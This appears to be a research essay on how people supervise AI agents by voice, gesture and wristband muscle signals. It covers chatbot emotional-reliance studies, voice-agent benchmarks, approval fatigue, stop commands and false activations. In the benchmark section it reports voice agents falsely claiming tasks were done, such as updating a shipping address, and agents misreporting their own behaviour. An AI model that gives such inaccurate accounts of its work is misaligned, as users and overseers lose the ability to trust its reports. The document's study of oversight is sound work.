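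The adjustment for time also makes the March comparison hard to interpret. On average, people with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer harms them, adjusting for time removes that harm from the comparison. The adjustment also undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, because people who type to a chatbot for six minutes a day may differ from people who talk to one for six minutes.

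In the March analysis, the apparent advantages of voice faded with heavier use. Among people who used the chatbot for longer, those with the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than those with text. After the revision, this is only a weak reason to doubt that a more neutral manner is automatically safer.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is harder to dismiss, but the trial can't show which caused which. Participants chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

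The trial's results may not apply to the heaviest users of voice systems. The average participant used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers required, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, that only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined the trial finished it. If people who disliked their version of the chatbot were more likely to leave, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

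### What people do when they choose voice themselves

The companion paper also covers ordinary ChatGPT users. Phang and colleagues had a language model search more than three million of their conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, and no human read the conversations.

In a separate preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the randomised trial, the chatbot's messages showed emotional signs more often in text than with either voice. One likely reason is that ordinary users choose voice when they want to talk about something personal, whereas the trial's participants had no choice. The method also counts a conversation as emotional if a single message qualifies, so long conversations are more likely to count.

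In the preliminary sample, conversations in Standard Voice Mode, the older cascaded system, showed slightly more emotional signs than those in the speech-to-speech Advanced Voice Mode. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a more natural voice drew out more emotion, but the comparison is rough, and Phang and colleagues suggest that users may not yet have been used to the newer mode.

Users differ widely in how often they show signs of emotional engagement with a voice assistant, and averages hide this. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months. Most users showed most of these signs rarely or never. The signs were common among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. In a separate survey with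 4,076 responses, a minority of users considered ChatGPT a friend.

The software analyzed transcripts of the voice conversations, so it would have missed affection or distress audible only in someone's tone. Both the trial and the platform study concern voice systems that OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-Live's full-duplex conversations are more like those between people, so the older results may understate or overstate its effects.

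### Emotional reliance on GPT-Live

OpenAI tested GPT-Live for emotional reliance before release, according to the system card. In one test, OpenAI transcribed voice conversations that people had agreed to share, generated responses from the model and graded them for safety. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88 (higher is better). OpenAI describes this as a slight regression that isn't statistically significant.

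If the scores are the share of acceptable responses, the failure rate rose from 12% to 18%. Assuming the responses are independent, this difference would be statistically significant only with at least about 270 prompts per model. The result is therefore consistent with either no change or a real decline that the test was too small to confirm.

The fall is more noteworthy because OpenAI built this test around the older models' failures, which should have favoured GPT-Live-1. GPT-Live-1 generally matched or beat its predecessor, and the card lists emotional reliance as the exception.

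GPT-Live matched or beat the older models in every category on a second test, which used difficult prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories, and include users who keep pushing the model towards unsafe replies. The real recordings are probably the better guide to emotional reliance, because it tends to develop over many exchanges. OpenAI also says that testers identified emotional reliance as a priority early on and that later rounds showed its fixes were robust, but it gives no figures for those rounds.

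Both tests grade the model's responses, so neither shows whether users become dependent. The card also doesn't mention grading how a response sounds. A model might give a lonely user good advice, such as to call a friend, but in a voice so intimate that she would rather keep talking to it.

### "Mhmm", laughter and breathing

Listeners say "mhmm" or "yeah" to show that they are following, without taking over the conversation. Linguists call these sounds backchannels. Between people, they are fairly good evidence of attention, because someone who has stopped following tends to go quiet or murmur at the wrong moment.

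A full-duplex model can make sounds like "mhmm" while the user is talking, and it can learn from recordings when people usually make them. Good timing requires the model to follow the conversation to some extent, so a well-timed "mhmm" carries some information. But it doesn't show that the model has registered a particular instruction, let alone that the instruction has reached a background model.

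Suppose the traveller says, "Nothing that lands after eight," and hears "mhmm". If a human travel agent had said this, she could reasonably assume that he had understood the limit and would search accordingly. She has much less reason to assume this with the voice system. A reply such as "Landing before eight, then" would be better evidence, because she would notice if the time was wrong.

Laughter can mislead her in a similar way. Suppose she jokes, "Put me in first class, why not," and the voice laughs. If a friend laughed, she would know he didn't mean to book it. But one model may produce the laugh while another handles the booking, and if the second model works from a transcript, it may treat the joke as an instruction.

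Speech models trained on human recordings can reproduce breathing. People often take a breath before a long answer and sigh when a task is tedious, so a listener may hear effort or reluctance in the model's voice. But a machine doesn't need air to speak, so a traveller who hears a breath before "let me look at those fares" can't tell from it whether a search has begun.

A sympathetic tone is also poor evidence of how the system will act. The systems that hung up on a crying caller in Bartelds and colleagues' paper could have sounded concerned while hanging up.

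### Should a machine sound like a machine?

Expressive voices have practical advantages. Intonation helps listeners pick out what's important, and stressing the first syllable of "non-refundable" serves some of the same purpose as bold type on a screen. This matters most to people who can't see or read a screen and may listen to a voice for hours a day. A warm voice can also comfort someone who is anxious, and people may use a system more readily if they like it. Waytz and colleagues similarly point out that self-driving cars are of little benefit if nobody is willing to use them.

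Synthetic voices can be more accessible than human-sounding ones, though. Many experienced users of screen readers, which read a display aloud to blind people, prefer plainly synthetic voices because these stay clear at very high speeds.

The main argument for artificial-sounding voices is that people should be able to tell at once that they are listening to a machine. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, have proposed running AI speech through a ring modulator, an audio effect that gives a voice the metallic buzz of an old film robot. This would most help people who haven't chosen to talk to an AI system, such as someone who answers a call from one. It wouldn't stop fraudsters, who could leave the effect out.

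The traveller already knows she is talking to a machine, so she would learn nothing new from a buzz. It would help her supervise only if it kept reminding her not to treat the voice as a person. Schroeder and Epley's experiments give this idea some support, because speech no longer made people more likely to think a human had written the words when its pace and intonation were flat. But the experiments measured guesses about who wrote the words, and a person can know that a machine wrote an answer and still believe it too readily.

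Listeners in Gaiser and Utz's experiments were more credulous than readers even though the voice was Alexa's, which suggests that an artificial voice offers limited protection against misplaced trust. The researchers didn't compare Alexa with a more human voice, which might have been more convincing still. The MIT and OpenAI trial didn't make that comparison either, because its neutral and engaging voices both sounded human and differed mainly in manner. A better test would be to give people the same faulty answers in a natural voice and a plainly synthetic one, then count how many errors they catch with each.

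Designers could also keep the parts of an expressive voice that help people understand it and drop the parts that imply feeling. For example, the voice could still stress "non-refundable" to help the traveller, without sighing first. This would preserve most of the accessibility benefits, though people who value the voice for comfort would lose some of that comfort.

### Does attachment weaken supervision?

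A person who has grown fond of a voice may be less willing to interrupt it, doubt it or switch to another system. There is a hint of this in Phang and colleagues' survey, where heavy users reported slightly more distress than other users at changes to the model, such as a new voice or personality. Such a user might resist an update even if it made the system more reliable.

In an exploratory analysis of the trial, reported in the March version, Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. Trust might lead to dependence or the reverse, or some people may be prone to both. The analysis can't show whether people trusted the chatbot too much, because it didn't compare their trust with how often the chatbot was right.

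In the driving experiment, participants blamed Iris and its makers less for the crash than they blamed the plain self-driving car and its makers. That was reasonable, since the other driver had caused the crash. But if a likeable voice also reduced blame for the machine's own mistakes, people would learn less from those mistakes and keep trusting it too much. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't include a crash that was the car's fault.

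Attachment might also improve supervision in some ways. Someone who has talked to the same assistant every day for months may know its habits, such as overlooking refund terms. If she enjoys the conversation, she may ask more questions before she approves a booking.

None of these studies measured whether attached users catch fewer mistakes or stop the system less often. To find out, researchers could give people an agent that does real tasks for them over several weeks, randomly assign its voice, and plant occasional errors in its work. They would need to recruit many heavy users, because strong signs of attachment are rare and an average over ordinary users could easily miss an effect on the few people who show them.

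## Can a person oversee an AI agent by voice?

The traveller's supervision matters most when she gives the agent a task, when it asks her to approve a risky step, while it works, and when she wants it to stop. How many errors she has to catch at each point depends on how often voice agents fail.

### How often do voice agents fail?

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, measured this with 278 customer-service tasks. A simulated customer phones a shop, an airline or a telecom company, for example to change a flight. A language model writes the customer's lines, and speech software reads them aloud. In the realistic version, customers have various accents and call from noisy places on bad lines. They also cough, interrupt, and talk to other people. The agent has to identify the caller, follow the company's rules and use its tools. The agent passes only if it leaves the company's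 database in the right state and tells the customer what they need to know.

In tests in March 2026, the three voice agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks in realistic conditions, and 31% to 51% when customers spoke clearly, in American accents, and never interrupted. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text.

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives these more recent scores:

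| Voice agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1 | 79.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra as background model | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol as background model | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% |

The scores come from a revised test, so they aren't directly comparable with the March results. GPT-Live also had a slightly different simulated caller and extra instructions to delegate, according to Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the ranking. If the revised test has about as many tasks as the original, luck could move any score by around five points. Even so, the two GPT-Live results are far enough apart to matter. They used different background models at different effort settings, but a caller would hear the same voice model.

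Google itself reported the 68.6% when it launched Extended Thinking, along with 35.1% on a banking version of the test, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026). The banking tasks come from *τ-Knowledge*, in which an agent handling support for a fictional financial company has to find the right policy among about 700 documents and then make the right changes to the customer's account. Text agents struggle with this too. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives that model a score of 38.1% on Sierra's banking test when working in text. Voice probably isn't the main reason for the low score, though the models differ and the task sets may too.

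To find out why agents fail, Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls, chosen from tasks that agents had managed in text or in clearer audio. The agent made the first serious mistake in 77 of them. Of these mistakes, 29 were reasoning errors, 26 were transcription errors, and 12 were cases where the agent made something up. One agent told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having tried to update it. Others did part of what the customer wanted and left the rest undone.

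A supervisor who only listens would find some of these errors hard to catch. *𝜏-voice*, from Sierra, the company behind the test, warns of agents that "hold a charming conversation while quietly failing the underlying task". Results from Artificial Analysis support this. It asks people to do the same errand, such as booking a dental appointment, with two unnamed voice agents and choose the one they prefer. The top-rated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting, made the correct final tool call in only 74.6% of eligible conversations, compared with 91.5% for GPT-Realtime-2.1 at its high setting. Yet the ratings imply that people would prefer the Gemini model to the GPT model about 71% of the time. They may have liked its speed or manner, and the ranking doesn't show whether they knew that a booking had failed, but a pleasant conversation is weak evidence that the agent has done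 the work.

### Giving the task

Voice makes it easier to give a full brief but harder to convey exact details. In Ray and colleagues' test, the agents got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them out.

Air traffic controllers also give exact instructions by voice, and their main protection against mishearing is the read-back, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993), Kim Cardosi examined 5,032 messages from American controllers to pilots and found that fewer than 1% led to a communication error. Controllers and pilots achieve this with training and standard phrases, so a traveller chatting to an agent shouldn't expect so few errors.

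Read-back fails if the controller doesn't notice that the pilot has repeated the wrong thing. William Monan's 1986 report for NASA, *The Hearback Problem*, describes many such incidents. People tend to hear what they expect, especially when they are busy and almost every earlier read-back was correct.

A traveller using a voice agent has to listen for errors when it repeats her instruction, as an air traffic controller does when a pilot reads one back. If the agent repeats the whole instruction at once, she has to check the destination, two dates, the refund condition and the permission to book from memory. Immanuel Barshi and Candace Farris found, using simulated air traffic instructions, that people follow up to about three spoken commands well and do much worse with more. The agent would do better to confirm the dates first and the conditions afterwards.

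### Approving a risky step

A traveller can approve an agent's action by voice without waiting until she is back at a keyboard. However, the meaning of "yes" or "okay" depends on the question, and the agent may treat her reply as the answer to a different question from the one she had in mind.

The worst accident in aviation history, which killed 583 people at Tenerife in 1977, involved this kind of ambiguity. A KLM co-pilot read back a route clearance and added that the plane was "at take-off". The controller thought this meant the plane was waiting on the runway. He replied "OK" and then told the crew to stand by, but another radio call interfered with the rest of his message. The captain had already begun his take-off without permission, and the plane hit another jet on the runway. Aviation authorities later restricted the word "take-off" to messages that give or cancel take-off clearance.

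A voice agent can cause a milder version of the same problem. If it says "The refundable fare is 260 euros, shall I go ahead?", the traveller may think she is approving a search for seats, while the agent treats her "okay" as permission to pay.

A person overseeing an agent by voice may also stop listening closely if it asks for approval too often. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The paper reviews research by others, mostly on agents supervised on a screen. In one study it cites, experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation". The more a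 machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests, which are also shown on a screen. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading them.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests oversight more directly, using agents that operate websites containing dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users. One agent ticked a box consenting to personalised advertising, which it treated as necessary for subscribing to a creator. In a second phase, people watched the best-performing agent on a screen and could take over at any time. Their oversight helped the agent avoid more of the tricks, though person and agent together still fell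 for some. It also increased people's mental load and led them to watch one part of the page at the expense of the rest.

These people could see the page, but a traveller with only earbuds wouldn't know about the consent box unless the agent mentioned it, and an agent that classifies the box as necessary has no reason to mention it. Voice might also worsen approval fatigue, because she can say "yes" while doing something else. But each spoken request takes several seconds, which gives developers a reason to make the agent ask less often. Nobody seems to have compared these two effects.

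### One bank transfer, approved in three ways

Suppose the traveller owes Ann Clark 615 euros for a holiday flat. She says, "Send six hundred and fifteen euros to Ann Clark." The agent prepares the payment and can get her approval in any of three ways:

- **A plain "yes".** The agent asks, "Shall I send it?"
- **Read-back.** The agent says, "Sending six hundred and fifty euros to Ann Clark. Is that right?"
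- **A screen.** Her phone displays the amount, the payee's full name and the end of the account number, and she taps to approve.

| What goes wrong | Does a plain "yes" catch it? | Does read-back? | Does a screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system hears 650 instead of 615 | No | Yes, if she listens | Yes, if she looks |
| The payment is to Anne Clarke, another of her contacts | No | No, the names sound the same | Yes, if she notices the spelling or account |
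| The voice model has the right amount, but the background model prepared a different one | No | Only if the agent reads from the prepared payment | Only if the phone displays the prepared payment |
| Someone nearby says "yes" | No | Only if she hears the exchange and objects | Yes, if only she can unlock the phone |
| She said the wrong amount herself | No | Sometimes | Sometimes, especially with the bill beside her |
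| A fraudster sent her the bill | No | No | Rarely |

As a rough calculation, suppose that in 1,000 transfers the agent gets the amount wrong 12 times and picks a payee whose name sounds like the right one eight times. She notices three-quarters of the mistakes she has a chance to notice. A plain "yes" catches none of the 20, read-back catches nine of the wrong amounts, and a screen catches 15 mistakes of both kinds. If each read-back takes six seconds, checking all the transfers takes 100 minutes, or about 11 minutes per mistake caught. If checking the phone takes 15 seconds, that rises to about 17 minutes. Both checks are worthwhile when a mistake could cost hundreds of euros. If fatigue halves the share she notices, the screen catches only seven or eight.

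It would make sense to use read-back for small payments to people she has paid before, and a screen for large payments and new payees. For small transfers between her own accounts, she could skip both.

The approval also has to apply to one specific payment. If the agent changes the amount or the payee after she says yes, the software should cancel her approval and ask again. For most remote electronic payments, European rules already require an authorisation code that is valid only for the specific amount and payee.

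None of these checks can confirm that the bank sent the money. She needs a receipt from the bank for that, because an agent could announce a transfer it never made, just as the earlier agent falsely claimed to have updated the shipping address.

### Following progress

Voice lets the traveller follow the agent's work while her eyes are busy. It can tell her "I've found three refundable fares" as she walks, and she can ask what it is doing. But she hears only the steps it reports, and she can't tell from silence whether it is working, waiting for her or stuck. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can also give misleading reports of their own behaviour, so updates should come from the airline's booking record where possible.

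Listening to an update also takes attention. David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah measured this in drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. On their scale of mental workload, driving with no other task scores 1, and driving while solving difficult memory and maths problems scores 5. In 2013, a hands-free phone call scored 2.27 and a speech-to-text system for messages scored 3.06, although drivers could use both without looking away from the road. In 2015, they reported that drivers could remain distracted for up to 27 seconds after using a car's voice system.

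Attention is limited, so a driver who keeps enough of it on the road probably has less left for noticing that the agent got a date wrong. Studies of talking while driving don't test this directly, because they measure the effect on driving rather than on supervision. Higher workload doesn't always lead to more crashes, and some large studies of ordinary driving have found no clear increase in risk from hands-free calls.

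A voice agent is also less helpful to a driver than a passenger is. In a 2008 simulator experiment, Frank Drews, Monisha Pasupathi and Strayer asked drivers to leave the motorway at a particular exit while talking to a friend, either by phone or in the car. About half of the drivers on the phone missed the exit, compared with about one in eight of those with a passenger. Passengers could see the traffic, and they sometimes stopped talking or helped the driver. A voice agent that can't see the road will keep reading out fares at a difficult junction.

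A driver shouldn't rely on a screen to check most fare conditions, because she has too little time to read them. American guidelines for built-in car displays recommend that a task require glances of no more than two seconds each and 12 seconds in total. At 238 words a minute, she could read about 48 words in 12 seconds. The agent should hold the payment until she has parked.

When she can safely look at a screen, it is probably best for her to speak her commands and see the results, as Pike recommends. She can say "only refundable fares that land before eight" faster than she could set the filters, then scan the list for anything she hadn't thought to ask about. But she has to stop and look, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest she could still miss things elsewhere on the page.

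### Stopping the agent

Saying "stop" is quicker than getting out a phone. But the word can mean "stop talking", "stop the task" or "undo what you just did", and voice systems usually do only the first automatically.

Interrupting a voice agent mainly affects its speech. In Ray and colleagues' test, when a customer interrupts, the software discards any speech that the agent has generated but the customer hasn't heard yet. The customer hears the voice go quiet, but the interruption doesn't change anything in the company's database or stop work already handed to a background model.

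For "stop" to end a task, the application has to keep track of every running task and send a cancellation directly to the software carrying it out, without relying on the voice model to pass it on. That software has to check for a cancellation before each step that spends money, sends a message or changes a record. The application should also withdraw the agent's permission to pay, so that a late payment fails even if the cancellation doesn't arrive. It also has to discard results that arrive after the user says "stop". Otherwise the agent may offer to book a flight the user no longer wants.

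Even a well-built stop command can arrive too late. If a cancellation takes two seconds to reach the agent, and the agent takes an irreversible step every 20 seconds on average, such a step will begin before the command arrives about one time in ten. The application therefore has to check with the airline and the hotel before it reports back. It can then say, "I've stopped. The flight isn't booked, but the hotel is, and you can cancel it free until Friday," so the user knows what she still has to do.

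The system also has to recognise the command. In the March tests, OpenAI's model reacted to almost every cough, murmur of "mm-hmm" and remark to another person, while Google's failed to respond to nearly a third of what customers said. Newer models may do better. If every cough cancelled a booking, people would turn the feature off, but a system that ignores ordinary remarks may also ignore "stop". As a compromise, the system could pause payments and other irreversible steps whenever the user interrupts, and cancel them only once her meaning is clear. With a button on her earbuds, the system wouldn't need to recognise a spoken command.

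Benchmarks have begun to cover these situations. According to *μ-Bench* (2026), newer tests such as *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) include users who withdraw a request or change their priorities halfway through. *μ-Bench* itself adds several speakers who have different permissions. With several speakers, different rules for stopping and approving would make sense. The agent should pause if the traveller's colleague shouts "stop, that's the wrong week!", because a mistaken pause does little harm, but it shouldn't accept his "yes" to a payment.

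### Does live conversation keep people better involved?

Thinking Machines' argument that live conversation lets people contribute more is most convincing for giving and revising instructions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often (in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%). This supports the argument indirectly, because if skilled supervision consists largely of interrupting at the right time, an interface that makes interrupting easy could help. However, those users could see the agent's work, which is presumably how they knew when to interrupt.

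Interruptions can also make the work worse. Ray and colleagues repeated their shop tasks with clear speech but added interruptions, murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people. The success rate fell from 71% to 57% for OpenAI's agent and from 45% to 33% for Google's, but rose from 48% to 52% for xAI's. The test didn't separate interruptions from the other changes, and the agents were older models. Still, if an agent loses track of its task when a person speaks up, speaking up won't improve its work. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a similar finding from the EVA-Bench benchmark, where no system was good at both completing tasks accurately and holding a conversation.

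A person can also take part in a conversation without knowing what the agent is doing. The traveller could spend ten minutes discussing neighbourhoods in Lisbon and feel involved while the background model books a non-refundable room. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at important points, so that people slow down and think before they approve something. Live voice systems aim to remove friction, and in a smooth conversation she may give a decision less thought than it deserves.

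Developers could keep the conversation fluent and still make requests for approval stand out. An agent could discuss hotels freely with a user and then, when it is ready to pay, stop talking, make her phone vibrate, and wait until she has looked at the booking.

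## What happens when a gesture or a muscle signal becomes a command?

If the traveller wears glasses with a display, she can approve a booking without getting out her phone. She reads the fare in the lens, then pinches her fingers together at her side. Because the sensor is on her own wrist, a colleague can't approve the booking by speaking at the wrong moment. But software still has to work out which movement she made and whether she meant it as a command.

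### From movement to command

Camera systems find the hand in each video frame, estimate where its joints are, and follow them over time. A rule or a trained classifier then identifies the gesture from those positions. If the tips of the thumb and index finger nearly touch, for example, the system registers a pinch. The system works only while the camera has a clear view of the hand. According to de Brocart's *META RAY-BAN DISPLAY*, hand-tracking cameras depend heavily on light and viewing angle and use more power than muscle sensors.

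An sEMG wristband detects gestures from muscle signals, so it doesn't need a view of the hand. When a person moves a finger, muscle fibres in the forearm produce tiny electrical pulses, and electrodes at the wrist pick up a mixture of them. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a research wristband built by their team at Meta. It takes 2,000 readings a second on each of 16 channels, and a filter removes slow changes caused by the band shifting on the arm. A neural network then estimates, 200 times a second, the probability of each of nine events: a thumb tap, four thumb swipes, and the press and release of the index or middle finger against the thumb. When one of these probabilities rises above 0.5, the software registers the gesture.

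### A decoder for people it has never met

The same pinch produces different signals in different people, and even in the same person after she takes the band off and puts it back on. When Kaifosh and Reardon trained separate decoders for 100 people, 98% of them did better with their own decoder than with anyone else's. To solve this, the team recorded thousands of people and trained one decoder for each task on all of them. They then tested each decoder on people who had never used one for that task.

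| Task | People recorded for training | People tested | Wristband (median) | Other methods (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to a target | 162 | 17 | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds with a trackpad |
| Making separate gestures | 4,900 | 24 | 0.88 a second | 1.45 a second with a game controller |
| Handwriting | 6,627 | 20 | 20.9 words a minute | 25.1 with a finger on a touch surface |

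Everyone completed every trial. The paper also gives the handwriting speed as 528 bits a minute, or 8.8 a second, but that counts about five bits per character. Zheng and Meister count one bit per character for English text, which would make the speed about 1.7 bits a second, much slower than typing.

The decoders needed no recordings from the new users, but about 80% of the handwriting group had coaching at first, mostly because they wrote too slowly and deliberately. The cursor task also began with a short procedure to measure each person's range of wrist speeds, and three of the 17 people had to repeat it.

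In the gesture task, the system detected the right gesture 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the gesture. The errors include people's own slips, which also happened with the game controller. For approving payments, it matters a great deal which gestures the system confuses. If the traveller held her index finger against her thumb to approve and her middle finger to refuse, about 26 of every 1,000 payments she refused would go through, because the system registered about 2.6% of middle-finger holds as index-finger holds. If she swiped her thumb up to approve and down to refuse, only about 1 in 1,000 would go through, because the system registered 0.1% of downward swipes as upward ones.

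### What has reached the market, and what later studies found

In January 2026, Meta began offering handwriting in WhatsApp and Messenger to some American owners of its Display glasses. By May it had made the feature generally available and opened the wristband's input to outside developers, according to ilsoftware.it's *Meta Ray-Ban introduce la scrittura virtuale sugli occhiali smart*. A July update added written commands, according to Multiplayer.it's *Scrivere nell'aria senza parlare*, and in August Meta gave early access to handwriting for using AI silently, according to Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026). Webnews' *Meta vuole far scrivere messaggi senza telefono* suggests that wearers could also use the band to confirm an action, but says its speed and accuracy in practice are still unclear.

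Outside Meta, most muscle-sensing systems still have to learn each user's signals first, according to *A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography* (2026). *LiteEMG-FM* (2026) adds that signals change with sensor placement, skin condition and muscle fatigue, and that accuracy drops significantly with new users or devices.

A decoder's accuracy on recordings may be a poor guide to how well people can control something with it. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026), 16 people steered a cursor with three personal decoders, which used recordings of their own muscles, and six general ones. On recordings, the best personal decoder was right 90.6% of the time and the best general one 73.1%. But people completed about as many trials with either kind, and their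 cursors took straighter paths with the general decoders. Accuracy on recordings may have predicted so little because people can correct the cursor when they see it drift. The study is small, and everyone practised on a general decoder first, which may have favoured the general decoders.

This is good news for steering a cursor, but less so for approving a payment, which the traveller can't correct along the way.

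### The Midas touch problem

Interfaces controlled by gestures or muscle signals can treat ordinary hand movements as commands. Eye-tracking researchers named the same problem, in which everything a person looks at becomes a command, after King Midas, who turned everything he touched to gold, including his food. *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (Eddy, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a presenter who controls her slides with a muscle sensor. When she stops to type a web address, her finger movements may advance the slides.

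Laboratory tests can easily miss accidental commands, because the participants are trying to give commands. *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (Dastgheib and Pourmahdian, 2026) compared hand pointing with simulated gaze in 69 people. Nearly all the gaze errors were accidental selections, while 95.7% of the hand errors were misses. This suggests that hand pointing is less prone to accidental selections when someone is aiming at a target, but it doesn't show what happens when they are washing up. *EITWatch* (2026), which tests a gesture-sensing smartwatch, included periods of relaxed movement but expressly doesn't claim that the watch can detect gestures in everyday life. About a third of Meta's gesture training data came from other activities, such as typing and finger snaps, which should help its decoder ignore them, but Kaifosh and Reardon don't report a false alarm rate for everyday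 wear.

Small error rates add up here as they do with smart speakers. Eddy and colleagues' main decoder makes ten decisions a second, so over 16 waking hours it would make

10 × 60 × 60 × 16 = 576,000 decisions.

If the device wrongly registers a command in one of every 100,000 decisions, the wearer gives about six unintended commands a day. At one in 1,000, or 99.9% accuracy, the wearer gives 576.

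These are averages, and false alarms would probably come in clusters, with many during an hour of cooking and none during a film. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system makes a decision. Meta's decoder updates 200 times a second, so at one error in 100,000 updates it could produce up to 20 times as many false alarms as a system that makes ten decisions a second. False alarms per day of ordinary wear would be a more useful figure for buyers, but measuring it takes time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 decisions without a false alarm, which would take more than eight hours of wear at ten decisions a second.

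Requiring several matching readings in a row before acting may prevent only some false commands. *SonarWatch* (2024) tested a watch that senses gestures with ultrasound and motion, and recorded 103 false touches when people raised their hands. Requiring three matching readings removed only 42 of them. It should have removed nearly all of them if the errors had been independent, but one arm movement can produce the same wrong reading several times in a row.

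### What an activation gate buys, and what it costs

An activation gate limits the time when a stray movement can trigger a command. Implanted devices can use one too. Suppose the traveller gives 40 commands a day and before each one makes a special gesture that opens the gate for five seconds. The system then accepts commands for 200 seconds a day instead of 57,600. At the same error rate, the expected number of unintended commands falls from about six a day to 0.02, or about seven a year. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the gate will sometimes open by accident and her hand is probably busier than usual while it is open.

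Seven errors a year are tolerable if the commands only dismiss notifications, but not if they can spend 400 euros. A payment should require an extra step, such as a second, different gesture while the amount is displayed.

Experiments support using a gate, although they don't show that it removes the problem. *VergeIO* (2025) describes glasses that respond to eye movements. While people ate, the system wrongly accepted 2.43% of the short stretches of signal it examined. When users had to raise their eyebrows to switch it on, the rate fell to 0.005%. At ten decisions a second, that would still mean about 29 false alarms in a 16-hour day. Only six people took part, for about half an hour each.

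Eddy and colleagues used a finger snap as the gate. Twenty people wore a muscle-sensing armband while they walked, typed, wrote, drove and used a phone, and from time to time they had to dismiss an alarm or steer a small robot. The system ignored more than 99.9% of the movements that weren't meant for it, but it caught only about 75% to 81% of deliberate snaps. At those rates, the traveller would have to snap her fingers 49 to 53 times to open the gate 40 times. If snapping and checking whether it worked takes two seconds each time, she would spend less than two minutes a day on it, though the effort may bother her more than the time. An earlier product, the Myo armband, used a double tap of the fingers as its gate, and users complained both that it was too sensitive and that it was hard to trigger.

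Eddy and colleagues argue that designers should accept missed gestures to avoid accidental ones, because a user can repeat a gesture that didn't register. Their argument holds for "pay" but not for "stop", because the agent may buy the ticket while the traveller repeats the gesture. If she has to open a gate before she can stop the agent, her first attempt will fail about one time in four or five. The stop gesture should therefore work without a gate, at least to pause the agent, even though this will cause some unnecessary pauses.

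### "That one"

Pointing can show which object a person means, which speech often does badly. If the traveller says "book that one" with six fares in front of her, the agent has to guess which she means unless she also points. *Put-That-There*, a famous early demonstration built at MIT around 1980, let a person move shapes on a wall-sized display by pointing and speaking.

Pointing is less precise than it feels. In 2016, the psychologists Oliver Herbort and Wilfried Kunde found that people who point tend to line up a fingertip with the target as they see it, while onlookers tend to follow the line of the arm. The two can therefore disagree about the target. A robot interpreting the gesture also has to choose which line to follow. If its estimate is wrong by five degrees, it will miss by 26 centimetres at a distance of three metres, enough to fetch the wrong cup from a table. The person may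 be able to make the target clear by adding a word such as "red".

In 2017, David Whitney and colleagues at Brown University tested a robot with 16 people who asked it for objects by speaking and gesturing. The robot treated both speech and gesture as uncertain evidence about which object the person wanted, and asked a question only when it was still unsure. It was about two seconds faster than the comparison system and slightly more accurate. For supervision, the question is as useful as the gesture, because it shows the person what the robot is about to do. A display can do this without a question by highlighting the chosen fare. Other researchers have combined muscle signals with brain signals to correct robots.

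Mid-air gestures lack the click of a button. *Objestures* (2025) cites research in which the lack of this feedback made people slower, less precise, and less likely to feel that they had caused the result. Muscle signals can show that the traveller has extended her finger without showing where it points, so pointing at objects in the room also needs a camera or a motion sensor.

Pointing and pinching are poor ways to express a condition. The traveller can choose a flight with a pinch, but she can't use one to say "unless it lands after eight" or "anything except the airport hotel". She can select a filter such as "refundable only" from a menu, but only if the designer included it. Sign languages can express conditions, but these systems recognise only a few gestures. American Sign Language marks an "if" clause partly with raised eyebrows, which a wristband can't detect.

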